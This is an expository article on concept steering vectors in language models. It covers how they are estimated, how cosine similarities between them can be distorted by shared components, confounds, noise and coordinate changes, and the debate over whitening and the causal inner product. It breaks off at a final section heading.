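# The geometry of concept steering vectors, and whether distinct concepts become aligned in training

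## What is a concept steering vector, and what does it mean for two of them to be aligned?

A concept steering vector is the difference between a neural network's internal representations of two inputs that differ in one concept, such as the gender of a person or the language of a text. Adding the vector to the network's internal state while it runs pushes the output towards that concept, so that a model about to write "king" may write "queen" instead. Researchers use these vectors to control language models. They also compare them, usually by the angle between them, to learn how a model arranges its information. Two steering vectors are *aligned* when they point in nearly the same direction. (The word is purely geometric here and has nothing to do with whether an AI system shares human values.)

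### From text to a next-token probability

Given a text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token of the text into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given position and layer is called an *activation*. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, which has 4,096 entries in each token vector and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

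A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}},$$

where the attention update brings in information from earlier positions in the text and the feed-forward update depends only on the position's own vector. The running sum is the *residual stream*, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a communication channel that all the components share. This additive design is why steering is so simple to carry out. If an experimenter adds a vector of their own at layer 12, it joins the sum like any other update, and every later layer receives it as part of its input.

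The vector that leaves the top of the stack at the last position is the *embedding* of the text so far, written $\lambda(x)$ for a text $x$. Usage varies on this point: *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses "embedding" for the vectors that go in at the bottom. The model also stores one vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary, the token's *unembedding*. To score a token, the model takes the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

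$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}.$$

Now compare two tokens. The denominator is the same for both, so it cancels, and what remains is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

The preference for "queen" over "king" depends on the context only through one difference vector. This follows from algebra for any model with this output layer, regardless of how the model represents gender.

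### Concepts, pairs and steering

Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. For example, one can switch a text from English to French without changing its meaning. They consider only concepts with two values and order the values, as in male⇒female, so that the sign of a difference has a meaning. A *counterfactual pair* is two inputs or tokens that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Whole contexts can also form pairs, such as the openings "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England".

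Clean pairs are hard to find. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding of its own, and Park and colleagues had 11 usable pairs for male⇒female. Sentence pairs that differ in exactly one respect are even harder to write.

Subtracting the vector of one word in a pair from that of the other gives a steering vector, for example $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$. Many researchers average the differences over a set of pairs and call the average the concept's steering vector. For concepts with no obvious word pairs, they use prompts. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, ask a model for its thoughts on general statements such as "Life is what you make of it", and begin half of the prompts with an instruction to personify someone afraid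 of marriage. The fear-of-marriage vector is the one that separates the activations of the two halves, and it can be extracted in several ways, from a plain difference of averages to regression. To steer, they replace each activation $h$ at the chosen layers with $h + \epsilon v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\epsilon$ is typically between −1 and 1. A positive $\epsilon$ makes the model express the fear, and a negative one suppresses it. On a benchmark of 512 concepts, their method successfully steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 towards about 95% of them, while earlier methods succeeded with fewer than half.

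*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) requires that adding a positive multiple of an attribute's vector to the context's representation raise the probability of the attribute. The log-odds formula above shows when this happens. Replacing $\lambda$ with $\lambda + cv$ adds $c$ times the inner product of $v$ with $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ to the log-odds of "queen" over "king". If that inner product is 10 and $c$ is 0.2, the log-odds rise by 2 and the odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

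Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 with the text "Long live the". Without steering, the model's most likely next token is "king". Adding 0.1 times the male⇒female vector to the embedding makes "Queen" the most likely token. At 0.2 the most likely token is lower-case "queen", and by 0.4 "king" has dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king", which differ only in capitalisation, stay the same. With the text "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", adding the vector makes "woman" the most likely word and "queen" the second, which suggests that the vector represents gender in general rather than one particular word. To construct the vector, they averaged over the gender pairs instead of using the raw difference between "queen" and "king", then rescaled the result in a way meant to leave unrelated concepts unchanged.

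### Measuring the angle

The standard measure of alignment is *cosine similarity*, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are orthogonal (at a right angle) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so a long vector and a short one can have a cosine similarity of 1.

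Suppose a toy model stores these vectors for four words:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 0, 1) |
| woman | (1, 2, 1) |
| king | (4, 1, 1) |
| queen | (4, 3, 2) |

Subtracting man from woman gives one gender vector, (0, 2, 0), and subtracting king from queen gives another, (0, 2, 1). Their inner product is 4 and their lengths are 2 and √5, so their cosine is 4/(2√5) ≈ 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. This is a *within-concept* cosine because both vectors represent gender and only the context (commoner or royal) differs.

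The same words also give a vector for royalty, king − man, which is (3, 1, 0). Its length is √10, and its inner product with the gender vector, woman − man, is 2. The cosine between the two vectors, a *between-concept* cosine, is therefore 2/(2√10) ≈ 0.32, which corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees.

The within-concept cosine and the cosine between concepts can change independently. If queen changes to (4, 3, 1), both gender vectors become (0, 2, 0), so the within-concept cosine is exactly 1, while the cosine between gender and royalty is still 0.32. If king then moves to (2, 3, 1) and queen to (2, 5, 1), the gender vectors remain parallel, but king − man becomes (1, 3, 0) and the cosine between gender and royalty rises to 0.95. A proof that a concept's own vectors become parallel therefore doesn't, by itself, show whether different concepts end up pointing the same way.

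The sign of the cosine between two concept vectors depends on the order chosen for each concept, so measuring gender from female to male instead of male to female changes 0.32 to −0.32. Its size means little unless we know the dimension of the space. Two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.58 in absolute value in three dimensions and about 0.016 in 4,096, so 0.32 would be unremarkable in the toy model and striking in LLaMA-2. The cosine also depends on the choice of inner product, and Park and colleagues show that training does not single out the ordinary one.

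### One concept or several

The phrase "steering vectors align" can refer to either of these two kinds of cosine. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses "steering vector" for the difference within *each* counterfactual pair, so gender has many steering vectors, such as one for king and queen and another for man and woman. In the paper's theorems, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training) aligns steering vectors in the sense that it makes these differences parallel to one another.

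When Jiang and colleagues measured LLaMA-2's unembeddings, the vectors of one concept were partly aligned with each other, and those of different concepts were almost orthogonal. They do not claim that gender and royalty merge, though a reader from the engineering literature, where a concept usually has a single averaged vector, could easily take their wording that way.

Researchers studied within-concept alignment before language models of this size existed. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that king − man + woman lands near queen in the vectors of a much smaller network, and for years researchers scored word vectors on analogy questions of this form, but the scores turned out to be unreliable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe word vectors reached 75% on one analogy test and less than 30% on a larger one. *Issues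 in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) points out that a right answer may show only that the answer lies close to one of the words in the question, as a plural noun tends to lie close to its singular. Reversing an analogy also changed accuracy considerably, although the offset was the same.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated two kinds of regularity that the old analogy test did not distinguish. The first is between classes of words. If countries occupy one region of the space and capital cities another, the differences between even mismatched pairs, such as France − London and China − Ottawa, will point in similar directions. The second is between matched pairs, where France is related to Paris as China is to Beijing. They found that several popular sets of word vectors do encode linguistic regularities, despite the flaws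 of the test. But parallel differences alone may show only that two classes of words occupy different regions, so the natural check is to compare them with the differences between shuffled pairs.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All this rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues trace its present popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They counted 612 papers using the term by December 2025, 447 of which appeared that year. Park and colleagues pointed out that people mean at least three things by the term.

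In the **subspace** sense, all the differences for a concept lie along one line, so queen − king is parallel to woman − man. This is the same as within-concept alignment. Park and colleagues tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. They estimated each concept's direction from all but one of its word pairs, then projected the remaining pair's difference onto that direction. The differences between real pairs aligned with the direction much more closely than those between random word pairs, except for the thing⇒part concept (bus and seats, for example).

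A researcher can detect a concept in an activation $h$ with a *linear probe*, a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ fitted on labelled examples so that $w\cdot h + b$ predicts the concept. The probe's accuracy depends heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99% accuracy. Earlier probes for black and white discs had reached only 62–75%, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Probes also pick up correlations. For example, if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French would include some maleness.

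**Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts as they were, as in the "Long live the" experiment.

Park and colleagues proved that the readings are connected. If the differences between unembeddings share a direction, that direction predicts the concept on the log-odds scale, by the same cancellation as above. If the differences between context embeddings share a direction, adding it changes only the target concept. The two directions coincide under a rescaled inner product. Lee and colleagues object to how others use these theorems, which cover only the last layer, while much steering happens in earlier layers. The objection seems right, because the proofs need the softmax output directly above the representation.

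Probes and steering vectors also remain different objects, even when both work. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show this with a change of coordinates. If we double the first entry of every activation, the first entry of a steering vector doubles too, but the first entry of a probe must halve to give the same reading. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates a consequence with the features "cat" and "happy", which probes can read perfectly even if their representation vectors are not orthogonal. In two dimensions, suppose cat is (1, 0) and happy is (1, 1), so their cosine is 0.71. The probe (1, −1) responds to cat and ignores happy, and the probe (0, 1) does the reverse. The cosine between these probes is −0.71, so using it as the cosine between the steering vectors would give the wrong sign.

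Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which *all* the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, so no single steering vector moves every day to the next. If the seven points are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday have a cosine of about −0.90, which means they point in nearly opposite directions.

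## How are steering vectors computed, and how far can the angle between them be trusted?

Steering vectors for real models are estimates. Researchers compute them from a few dozen or a few hundred prompts, at one layer and one token position, by one of several methods. Each of these choices can change the vector's direction, so a cosine of 0.3 between two concepts' vectors may come from how the model represents the concepts or from the wording of the prompts.

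### Four estimators

Most steering work uses the *difference of means*. Take $K$ prompts $x_i^+$ that express the concept and $K$ prompts $x_i^-$ that don't, record the activation $h_\ell$ for each at layer $\ell$, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} h_\ell(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} h_\ell(x_i^-).$$

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) takes the activations at the last token of each prompt and then divides $v_\ell$ by its length, which doesn't change its direction. In a plain average, pairs with larger differences have more influence on the direction. If one pair's difference is (10, 0) and another's is (0, 1), the average is about 6 degrees from the first. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes an estimator that scales every difference to length 1 before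 adding them, which would put the vector 45 degrees from each.

The second estimator is the weight vector of a linear probe. If the activations of the two groups form Gaussian clouds with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (which records how the entries vary, and vary together, within a group), then the best linear classifier has weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

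This is linear discriminant analysis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses it alongside logistic regression, the more common probe, on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the entries that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. If the difference of means is (1, 3) and the within-group variances are 1 and 9, the probe is (1, 1/3), and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.6. More data will not bring them together, because the gap does not come from sampling noise. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a feature's probe vector can be nearly orthogonal to the vector that represents it. The gap closes if the lengths of both kinds of vector stay close to 1.

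The *recursive feature machine*, which Davarmanesh and colleagues use in most of their steering experiments, allows for a nonlinear relation between activation and concept. It fits a smooth function $f$ that predicts the label from the activation, computes the gradient of $f$ at each of the $n$ training examples, and averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}.$$

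The matrix $M$ is large along directions in which a small change in the activation changes the prediction a lot. The algorithm refits $f$ with distances measured through $M$, which gives those directions more weight, and repeats. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of $M$, the unit vector $v$ that makes $v^\top M v$ largest. When $f$ is linear, every gradient equals $w$, so the procedure returns the probe direction. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, because $-v$ is also a top eigenvector, so someone has to choose an orientation before the sign of a cosine means anything.

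Finally, one can train the vector itself. The experimenter freezes the model, adds $v$ to the activation at one layer, and adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until the model produces the desired outputs $y_i$:

$$v = \arg\min_v \; -\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\; h_\ell \to h_\ell + v).$$

Vectors optimised in this way tend to steer better than differences of means. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison on Google's Gemma 2 models, scored from 0 to 2 on whether the output follows the original prompt, follows the steering instruction and reads fluently. Directly trained vectors scored 0.51 and differences of means 0.18 on the model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.63 and 0.32 on the one with 9 billion.

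### Different vectors with the same effect

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares optimised steering vectors with difference-based ones in Gemma 3 12B, which bears on how the angle changes with the method. In one task, the training examples give distances and compass directions between real cities and an unnamed "City 12345", and the test is whether the model can then name the city. In another, a random six-letter name stands for a numerical function, such as division by four. Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector that is added only at the codename's tokens. An obvious guess is that this vector should be the average activation over many uses of the real name, such as "London", minus the activation at the codename.

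The difference vector steers well in early layers, but the trained vector had a very low cosine with it. For functions, the trained vector's cosine with the same function's difference vector was no higher than with the difference vectors of other functions. When Wang and colleagues trained the vector for one function five times with different random seeds, the five vectors also had low cosines with one another.

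The training loss constrains $v$ only through its effect on the outputs, so two runs can produce vectors that have the same effect but point in very different directions. Suppose the whole effect comes from the part of $v$ along a unit vector $u$, and each run also leaves an arbitrary remainder, orthogonal to $u$ and three times as long. Two runs then give $u + 3n_1$ and $u + 3n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are unrelated unit vectors. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are orthogonal, the cosine between the two results is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, even though both contain the same useful part. A low cosine between two optimised vectors is therefore poor evidence that they do different things.

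A steering vector also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Braun computed differences of means from seven prompt formats for the same behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. The resulting vectors had distinct directions but similar steering performance. Token position can matter more. Davarmanesh and colleagues end all their prompts with the same header, a few tokens that introduce the model's turn. Vectors read at the marker that opens the header successfully steered Llama 3.1 8B towards about 75% of the fears in their benchmark, compared with about 10% for vectors read at the marker that closes it, two tokens later. For moods, the success rate was 73% at the opening marker and 99% at the closing one. Comparing a fear with a mood at one fixed token therefore probably means comparing a good estimate with a bad one.

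### The chance baseline

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. Rotating the space doesn't change the cosine, so we can assume the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. For LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, this gives the standard deviation of 0.016 mentioned earlier, so a cosine of 0.05 is about three standard deviations from the mean.

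This baseline is too low in two common situations. Comparing 512 concepts with each other gives over 130,000 pairs, and the largest cosine among that many random pairs would be about 0.07. More seriously, activations do not spread evenly over the available dimensions. If a single direction carries just 10% of the variance of otherwise random differences, the standard deviation of their cosines rises from 0.016 to about 0.09. The safest baseline is therefore the cosines between "steering vectors" computed from the same model's activations after shuffling the prompt labels.

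### Three distortions

**A shared component.** Let $a$ and $b$ be the true vectors of two concepts, orthogonal and of length 1. Suppose the prompts for both concepts add the same extra piece $rs$, where $s$ is a unit vector orthogonal to both. The researcher then measures $a + rs$ and $b + rs$, whose cosine is

$$\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}.$$

If the extra piece is as long as the concept vectors ($r = 1$), two unrelated concepts have a cosine of 0.5. At $r = 2$, the cosine is 0.8.

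Only half of the fear-of-marriage prompts contain an instruction to personify someone, so the difference between the two halves contains the fear and may also contain whatever the model computes when given any instruction to play a role. The vector for fear of spiders would share that second component. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a second network to generate steering vectors from instructions. When that network was also given the prompt to be steered, its vectors for different concepts resembled each other, which they attributed to shared templates and linguistic structure. The resemblance was much weaker when the network was given only the steering instruction.

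A better remedy is to change the contrast so that both sets of prompts include an instruction to personify someone and only the fear differs. Subtracting the average of all the concept vectors also removes the shared component, but it biases the angles. If $N$ concept vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, the subtraction gives every pair a cosine similarity of $-1/(N-1)$. This bias is negligible for 500 concepts, but with only two, the vectors become exact opposites whatever their original angle.

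**Confounded data.** Suppose the examples for concept B also differ in concept A. For instance, 75% of the French texts might be about men, against 25% of the English ones. The two groups then differ by the whole of the language vector and half of the gender vector, so the researcher measures $b + 0.5a$. Its cosine with $a$ is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25}} \approx 0.45,$$

although the model keeps the two concepts perfectly orthogonal. The choice of estimator matters here. Gender also varies *within* each language group, so a probe of the form $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ gives the gender direction less weight. If the remaining noise has a variance of 0.1 in each direction, the probe's cosine with $a$ is 0.17. It doesn't fall to zero, because gender does help to predict the language in these texts. Balancing the data removes the problem for either method, with equal numbers of French texts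 about men, French texts about women, and so on.

**Noise.** The first two distortions usually push cosines away from zero, and sampling noise pulls them towards it. Write the estimate of A's vector as $\hat v_A = v_A + e_A$. In a high-dimensional space, independent errors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the true vectors. They leave the inner product of two estimates about where it was and make both estimates longer, so the cosine shrinks:

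$$\cos(\hat v_A, \hat v_B) \approx \cos(v_A, v_B)\,\sqrt{R_A R_B}, \qquad R_A = \frac{\|v_A\|^2}{\|v_A\|^2 + \|e_A\|^2}.$$

$R_A$ is also the cosine between two independent estimates of the same vector, so a researcher can measure it by splitting the prompts in half and computing a vector from each half. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are both 0.5 and the true cosine is 0.8, the measured cosine is 0.4. Psychologists have corrected correlations for unreliable tests in the same way since Charles Spearman proposed the method in 1904.

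The formula holds only if the errors are independent. They are not when two concepts share one set of neutral prompts, because both vectors then subtract the same noisy average. If neither set of concept prompts differs systematically from the neutral ones, both vectors are pure noise, yet their cosine is still about 0.5 when all three sets are the same size.

### Sample size and layer

Braun found that for most of the 36 datasets about 150 samples were enough for the steering vector to stabilise. How far this carries over to other data depends on how well the individual differences agree. Let $c$ be the average cosine between the differences from two separate pairs, and assume that they all have similar lengths. The average of $n$ of them then has reliability

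$$R = \frac{nc}{1 + (n-1)c}.$$

With $c = 0.05$, 150 pairs give a reliability of 0.89. With $c = 0.01$, they give only 0.60, and a study comparing two such vectors would report a true cosine of 0.5 as 0.3. Agreement between the differences also predicts how reliably the vector steers, which is a different kind of reliability. A stable vector can still be the wrong one, because more prompts from the same template shrink the error $e_A$ but don't change the shared component or the confound.

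A concept's direction also changes between layers. Henry followed 17 concepts through 29 models, which gives 493 combinations. For each, Henry picked out a stretch of layers around a peak in how well the concept separates the two groups of prompts, then compared the difference of means at the start of the stretch with the one at the end. The average absolute cosine was 0.285, and 91.5% of the combinations were below 0.5. Henry estimates that noise alone would leave a cosine of 0.970, so noise can't explain the change. The direction keeps changing after the end of a stretch, with an average cosine of 0.83 from one layer to the next where there was a next layer to compare.

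Henry calls this rotation, but the residual stream is additive, so the layers in between could instead leave the original difference vector untouched and add an orthogonal vector 3.4 times as long. The cosine between start and end would also be about 0.285, but a probe could still read the old direction. In a real rotation, the old component disappears. The cosine does not distinguish these two cases. In both, comparing concepts requires vectors from the same layer, and the result for one layer may not hold for another. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), for example, the cosine between a reasoning and a safety direction, under a rescaled inner product, starts at +0.47 in the first layer, crosses zero around layer 10 and reaches −0.23 at layer 30.

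### Predictions do not fix the angle

Even if the researcher has the exact vectors, the model's predictions do not determine the angle between them, as Park and colleagues pointed out.

A token's score, as before, is $\lambda \cdot \gamma$. Choose any invertible matrix $A$. Multiply every unembedding by $A$ and every embedding by the inverse transpose of $A$, written $A^{-\top}$. The score becomes

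$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma) = \lambda^\top A^{-1} A\,\gamma = \lambda^\top \gamma,$$

the same as before. Every next-token probability stays the same, and so does the training loss, which depends on the vectors only through those probabilities.

The angles do not stay the same. Take a vocabulary of four words, in which the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents language, and let

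$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A context with the embedding (2, 3) now has the embedding (2, 1), and the words score as follows.

| Word | Unembedding before | Unembedding after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 |
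| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 |

The change alters the angles between the vectors without affecting the model's behaviour. Before it, the gender vector (queen − king) is (1, 0) and the language vector (roi − king) is (0, 1), so they are orthogonal. Afterwards they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. The vectors one would add to the *embedding* to steer gender or language alone also start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), but they become (1, −1) and (0, 1), with a cosine of −0.71.

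Training produces one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in it are real. But they point out that an angle that depends on the choice of $A$ is a fact about only that set of weights, so anyone who wants to claim it for the model in general has to show that it survives retraining with other seeds. Gradient descent may also be more likely to produce some choices of $A$ than others, even though the loss is the same for all of them, in which case the ordinary angle would be informative.

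The freedom to change vectors without changing the network's function is clearest inside attention, where each head compares a *query* vector with a *key* vector by their inner product. Multiplying all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix and all its keys by the inverse transpose leaves the function intact but can change the cosines between keys. Those cosines are therefore not properties of the function, though some methods use them to decide what a model can discard from a long text. Many current models encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys, which restricts the choice of matrix but still leaves some freedom. The change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it is not an argument against measuring angles there.

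### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues' answer was to choose an inner product under which the unembedding vectors of any two *causally separable* concepts are orthogonal. They call this a *causal inner product*. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable, because king, queen, roi and reine all exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't switch from English to both French and Russian at once.

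To find one, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns the vocabulary and not running text, where such correlations are common. Now put the unembedding vectors of $d$ mutually separable concepts into the columns of a matrix $G$, and the matching steering vectors into the columns of $L$. Steering one concept must leave the others alone, so with suitable scaling $L^\top G = I$. Let $\Sigma_\gamma$ be the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary. The assumption makes $L^\top \Sigma_\gamma L$ a diagonal matrix $D$. Substituting $L = (G^{-1})^\top$ and rearranging gives

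$$G^\top \Sigma_\gamma^{-1} G = D^{-1},$$

which is diagonal too. The concept vectors are therefore orthogonal under the inner product

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top \Sigma_\gamma^{-1} \gamma',$$

the form that Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, also use.

The causal inner product has the advantage of staying the same when the unembeddings change by $A$, because their covariance changes to $A\Sigma_\gamma A^\top$ and the two changes cancel. In the four-word example, the covariance after the change is $\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ and its inverse is $4\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$, so the causal inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is still 0.

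Multiplying an unembedding vector by $\Sigma_\gamma^{-1}$ turns it into a steering vector. For gender, this gives (4, −4) in the changed coordinates. Adding that vector raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" and of "reine" relative to "roi", but doesn't change the probability of "roi" relative to "king". The "Long live the" experiment used this rescaling.

Multiplying every vector by $\Sigma_\gamma^{-1/2}$ and then taking ordinary cosines is equivalent to using the causal inner product. Statisticians call this step *whitening*, because afterwards the vocabulary vectors vary equally in all directions.

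### Does whitening make everything orthogonal?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening comes close to making all concepts orthogonal. Park and colleagues' definition requires separable concepts to be orthogonal but allows inseparable ones to be orthogonal too, so an inner product that makes all concepts orthogonal would satisfy it. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever the model had learned. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal anyway.

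Park and colleagues extended their theory to hierarchies such as mammals within animals, and found the orthogonality it predicts. Golechha and colleagues ran tests on Gemma 2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, so the chance level for cosine similarity is about 0.022. They also found orthogonality with emotion words, including between joy and sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The result was the same for categories made of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

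The result for meaningless categories follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an invented category has three members, whose token vectors $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ are orthogonal and of length 1, and the category's vector $m$ is their average. Under the theory, $m$ should be orthogonal to $t_1 - m$, the step from the category to one of its members. This holds because $m \cdot t_1$ and $m \cdot m$ both equal 1/3.

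Park and colleagues responded by comparing real categories with random ones. The difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors is nearly orthogonal to the "animal" vector, but when a random vector $q$ replaces "animal", the difference is not orthogonal to $q$. Lee and colleagues do not think this comparison helps much, because a random vector is almost orthogonal to the "mammal" vector. The inner product of (mammal − $q$) with $q$ is therefore about $-\|q\|^2$, which can't be zero, so the random control was bound to fail the orthogonality test.

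Two better replies to this criticism are still only partial. A reader of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier post with the same criticism, repeated the test with random tokens and found similar shapes. The random sets lay closer to the centre than the animal words did, so lengths may carry information that is missing from the angles. Marinov and colleagues concede that near-orthogonality can arise from whitening, so they look at which pairs depart from it. In three models, they studied 28 contrasts between eight European languages and found that the departures followed known relations between the languages.

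That is a more sensible test, but part of the pattern again follows from arithmetic. English⇒French and English⇒German both subtract English words. If those words are the same and all the word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the two contrasts have a cosine of 0.5 in any model, trained or not. Pairs of contrasts with no language in common, such as Italian⇒Portuguese and French⇒Spanish, are informative because a shared word can't explain their similarity.

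Whitening may also remove meaningful overlap between concepts. People's judgements of what is kind and what is soft overlap, for example, and an inner product built to make separable concepts orthogonal will tend to remove that overlap. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that the positions of words along semantic directions agreed less with human ratings after whitening. Without whitening, the cosines between directions had a correlation of 0.76 with the associations in survey answers.

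Results for unembeddings may not carry over to activations. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) compared concept directions with matched random directions in 17 models. In all of them, the directions taken from activations put less weight than chance on the axes along which the vectors vary most. In the four models tested, differences between vocabulary vectors put more weight than chance on those axes. Whitening magnifies low-variance axes, so it affects the two kinds of vector differently.

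*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* whitens each layer with a covariance matrix estimated from 600 activations. If the layer has more than 600 dimensions, the estimate has zero variance along some directions and can't be inverted. The paper uses the standard fix, which is to add a small constant (0.001) to the diagonal. The size of that constant then determines how much weight whitening gives to the directions with no variance.

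Given this objection, a near-zero whitened cosine should not be cited as evidence that a model has learned to keep two concepts apart. The objection does not rule out using the causal inner product to build steering vectors. When Park and colleagues tried vectors built with $\Sigma_\gamma^{-1}$, they changed the intended concept and left others alone, which high-dimensional geometry alone would not produce.

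### Checking a reported cosine

Suppose a study reports a cosine of 0.30 between the vectors of two concepts in a model with 4,096 dimensions. That is 19 times the standard deviation for random directions, too large to expect from two random directions. The first check is to shuffle the labels and compute the cosine between the resulting vectors, using the same prompts, layer and token. If those cosines range up to 0.2 or 0.3, the reported 0.30 is not evidence that the two concepts are aligned.

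Next come the split halves. If two independent estimates of each concept have a cosine of 0.75, the noise formula gives $0.30/0.75 = 0.40$ for the true vectors. Then take several concepts that have nothing to do with each other and compute their vectors with the same template. Say their cosines, corrected in the same way, average $t = 0.20$. If a shared component is responsible, the part of the cosine that belongs to the two concepts is

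$$\frac{0.40 - t}{1 - t} = \frac{0.20}{0.80} = 0.25.$$

Correcting for noise raised the figure and correcting for the template lowered it, so making only one of these corrections can leave the figure too high or too low.

The study has to balance the prompts for each concept with respect to the other, or at least measure how far the two groups differ in it, because no formula can correct for confounded data. It should also repeat the comparison with a second estimator and at several layers. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) notes that a state's position along a fitted direction depends on the layer, the data, the centring, the inner product and the extraction method. The angle between two such directions depends on the same choices. If the study uses whitening, it has to apply the same whitening to the random vectors before comparing them with the real ones.

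The last check, which doesn't use angles, is to add one concept's vector to the activations and measure how far the log-odds of the *other* concept move, relative to the effect of a random vector of the same length. A change of coordinates by $A$ and $A^{-\top}$ alters every cosine in the four-word example, but leaves this shift in log-odds exactly the same if the steering vector is transformed along with the embeddings.

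## Why does gradient descent make the steering vectors of one concept parallel?

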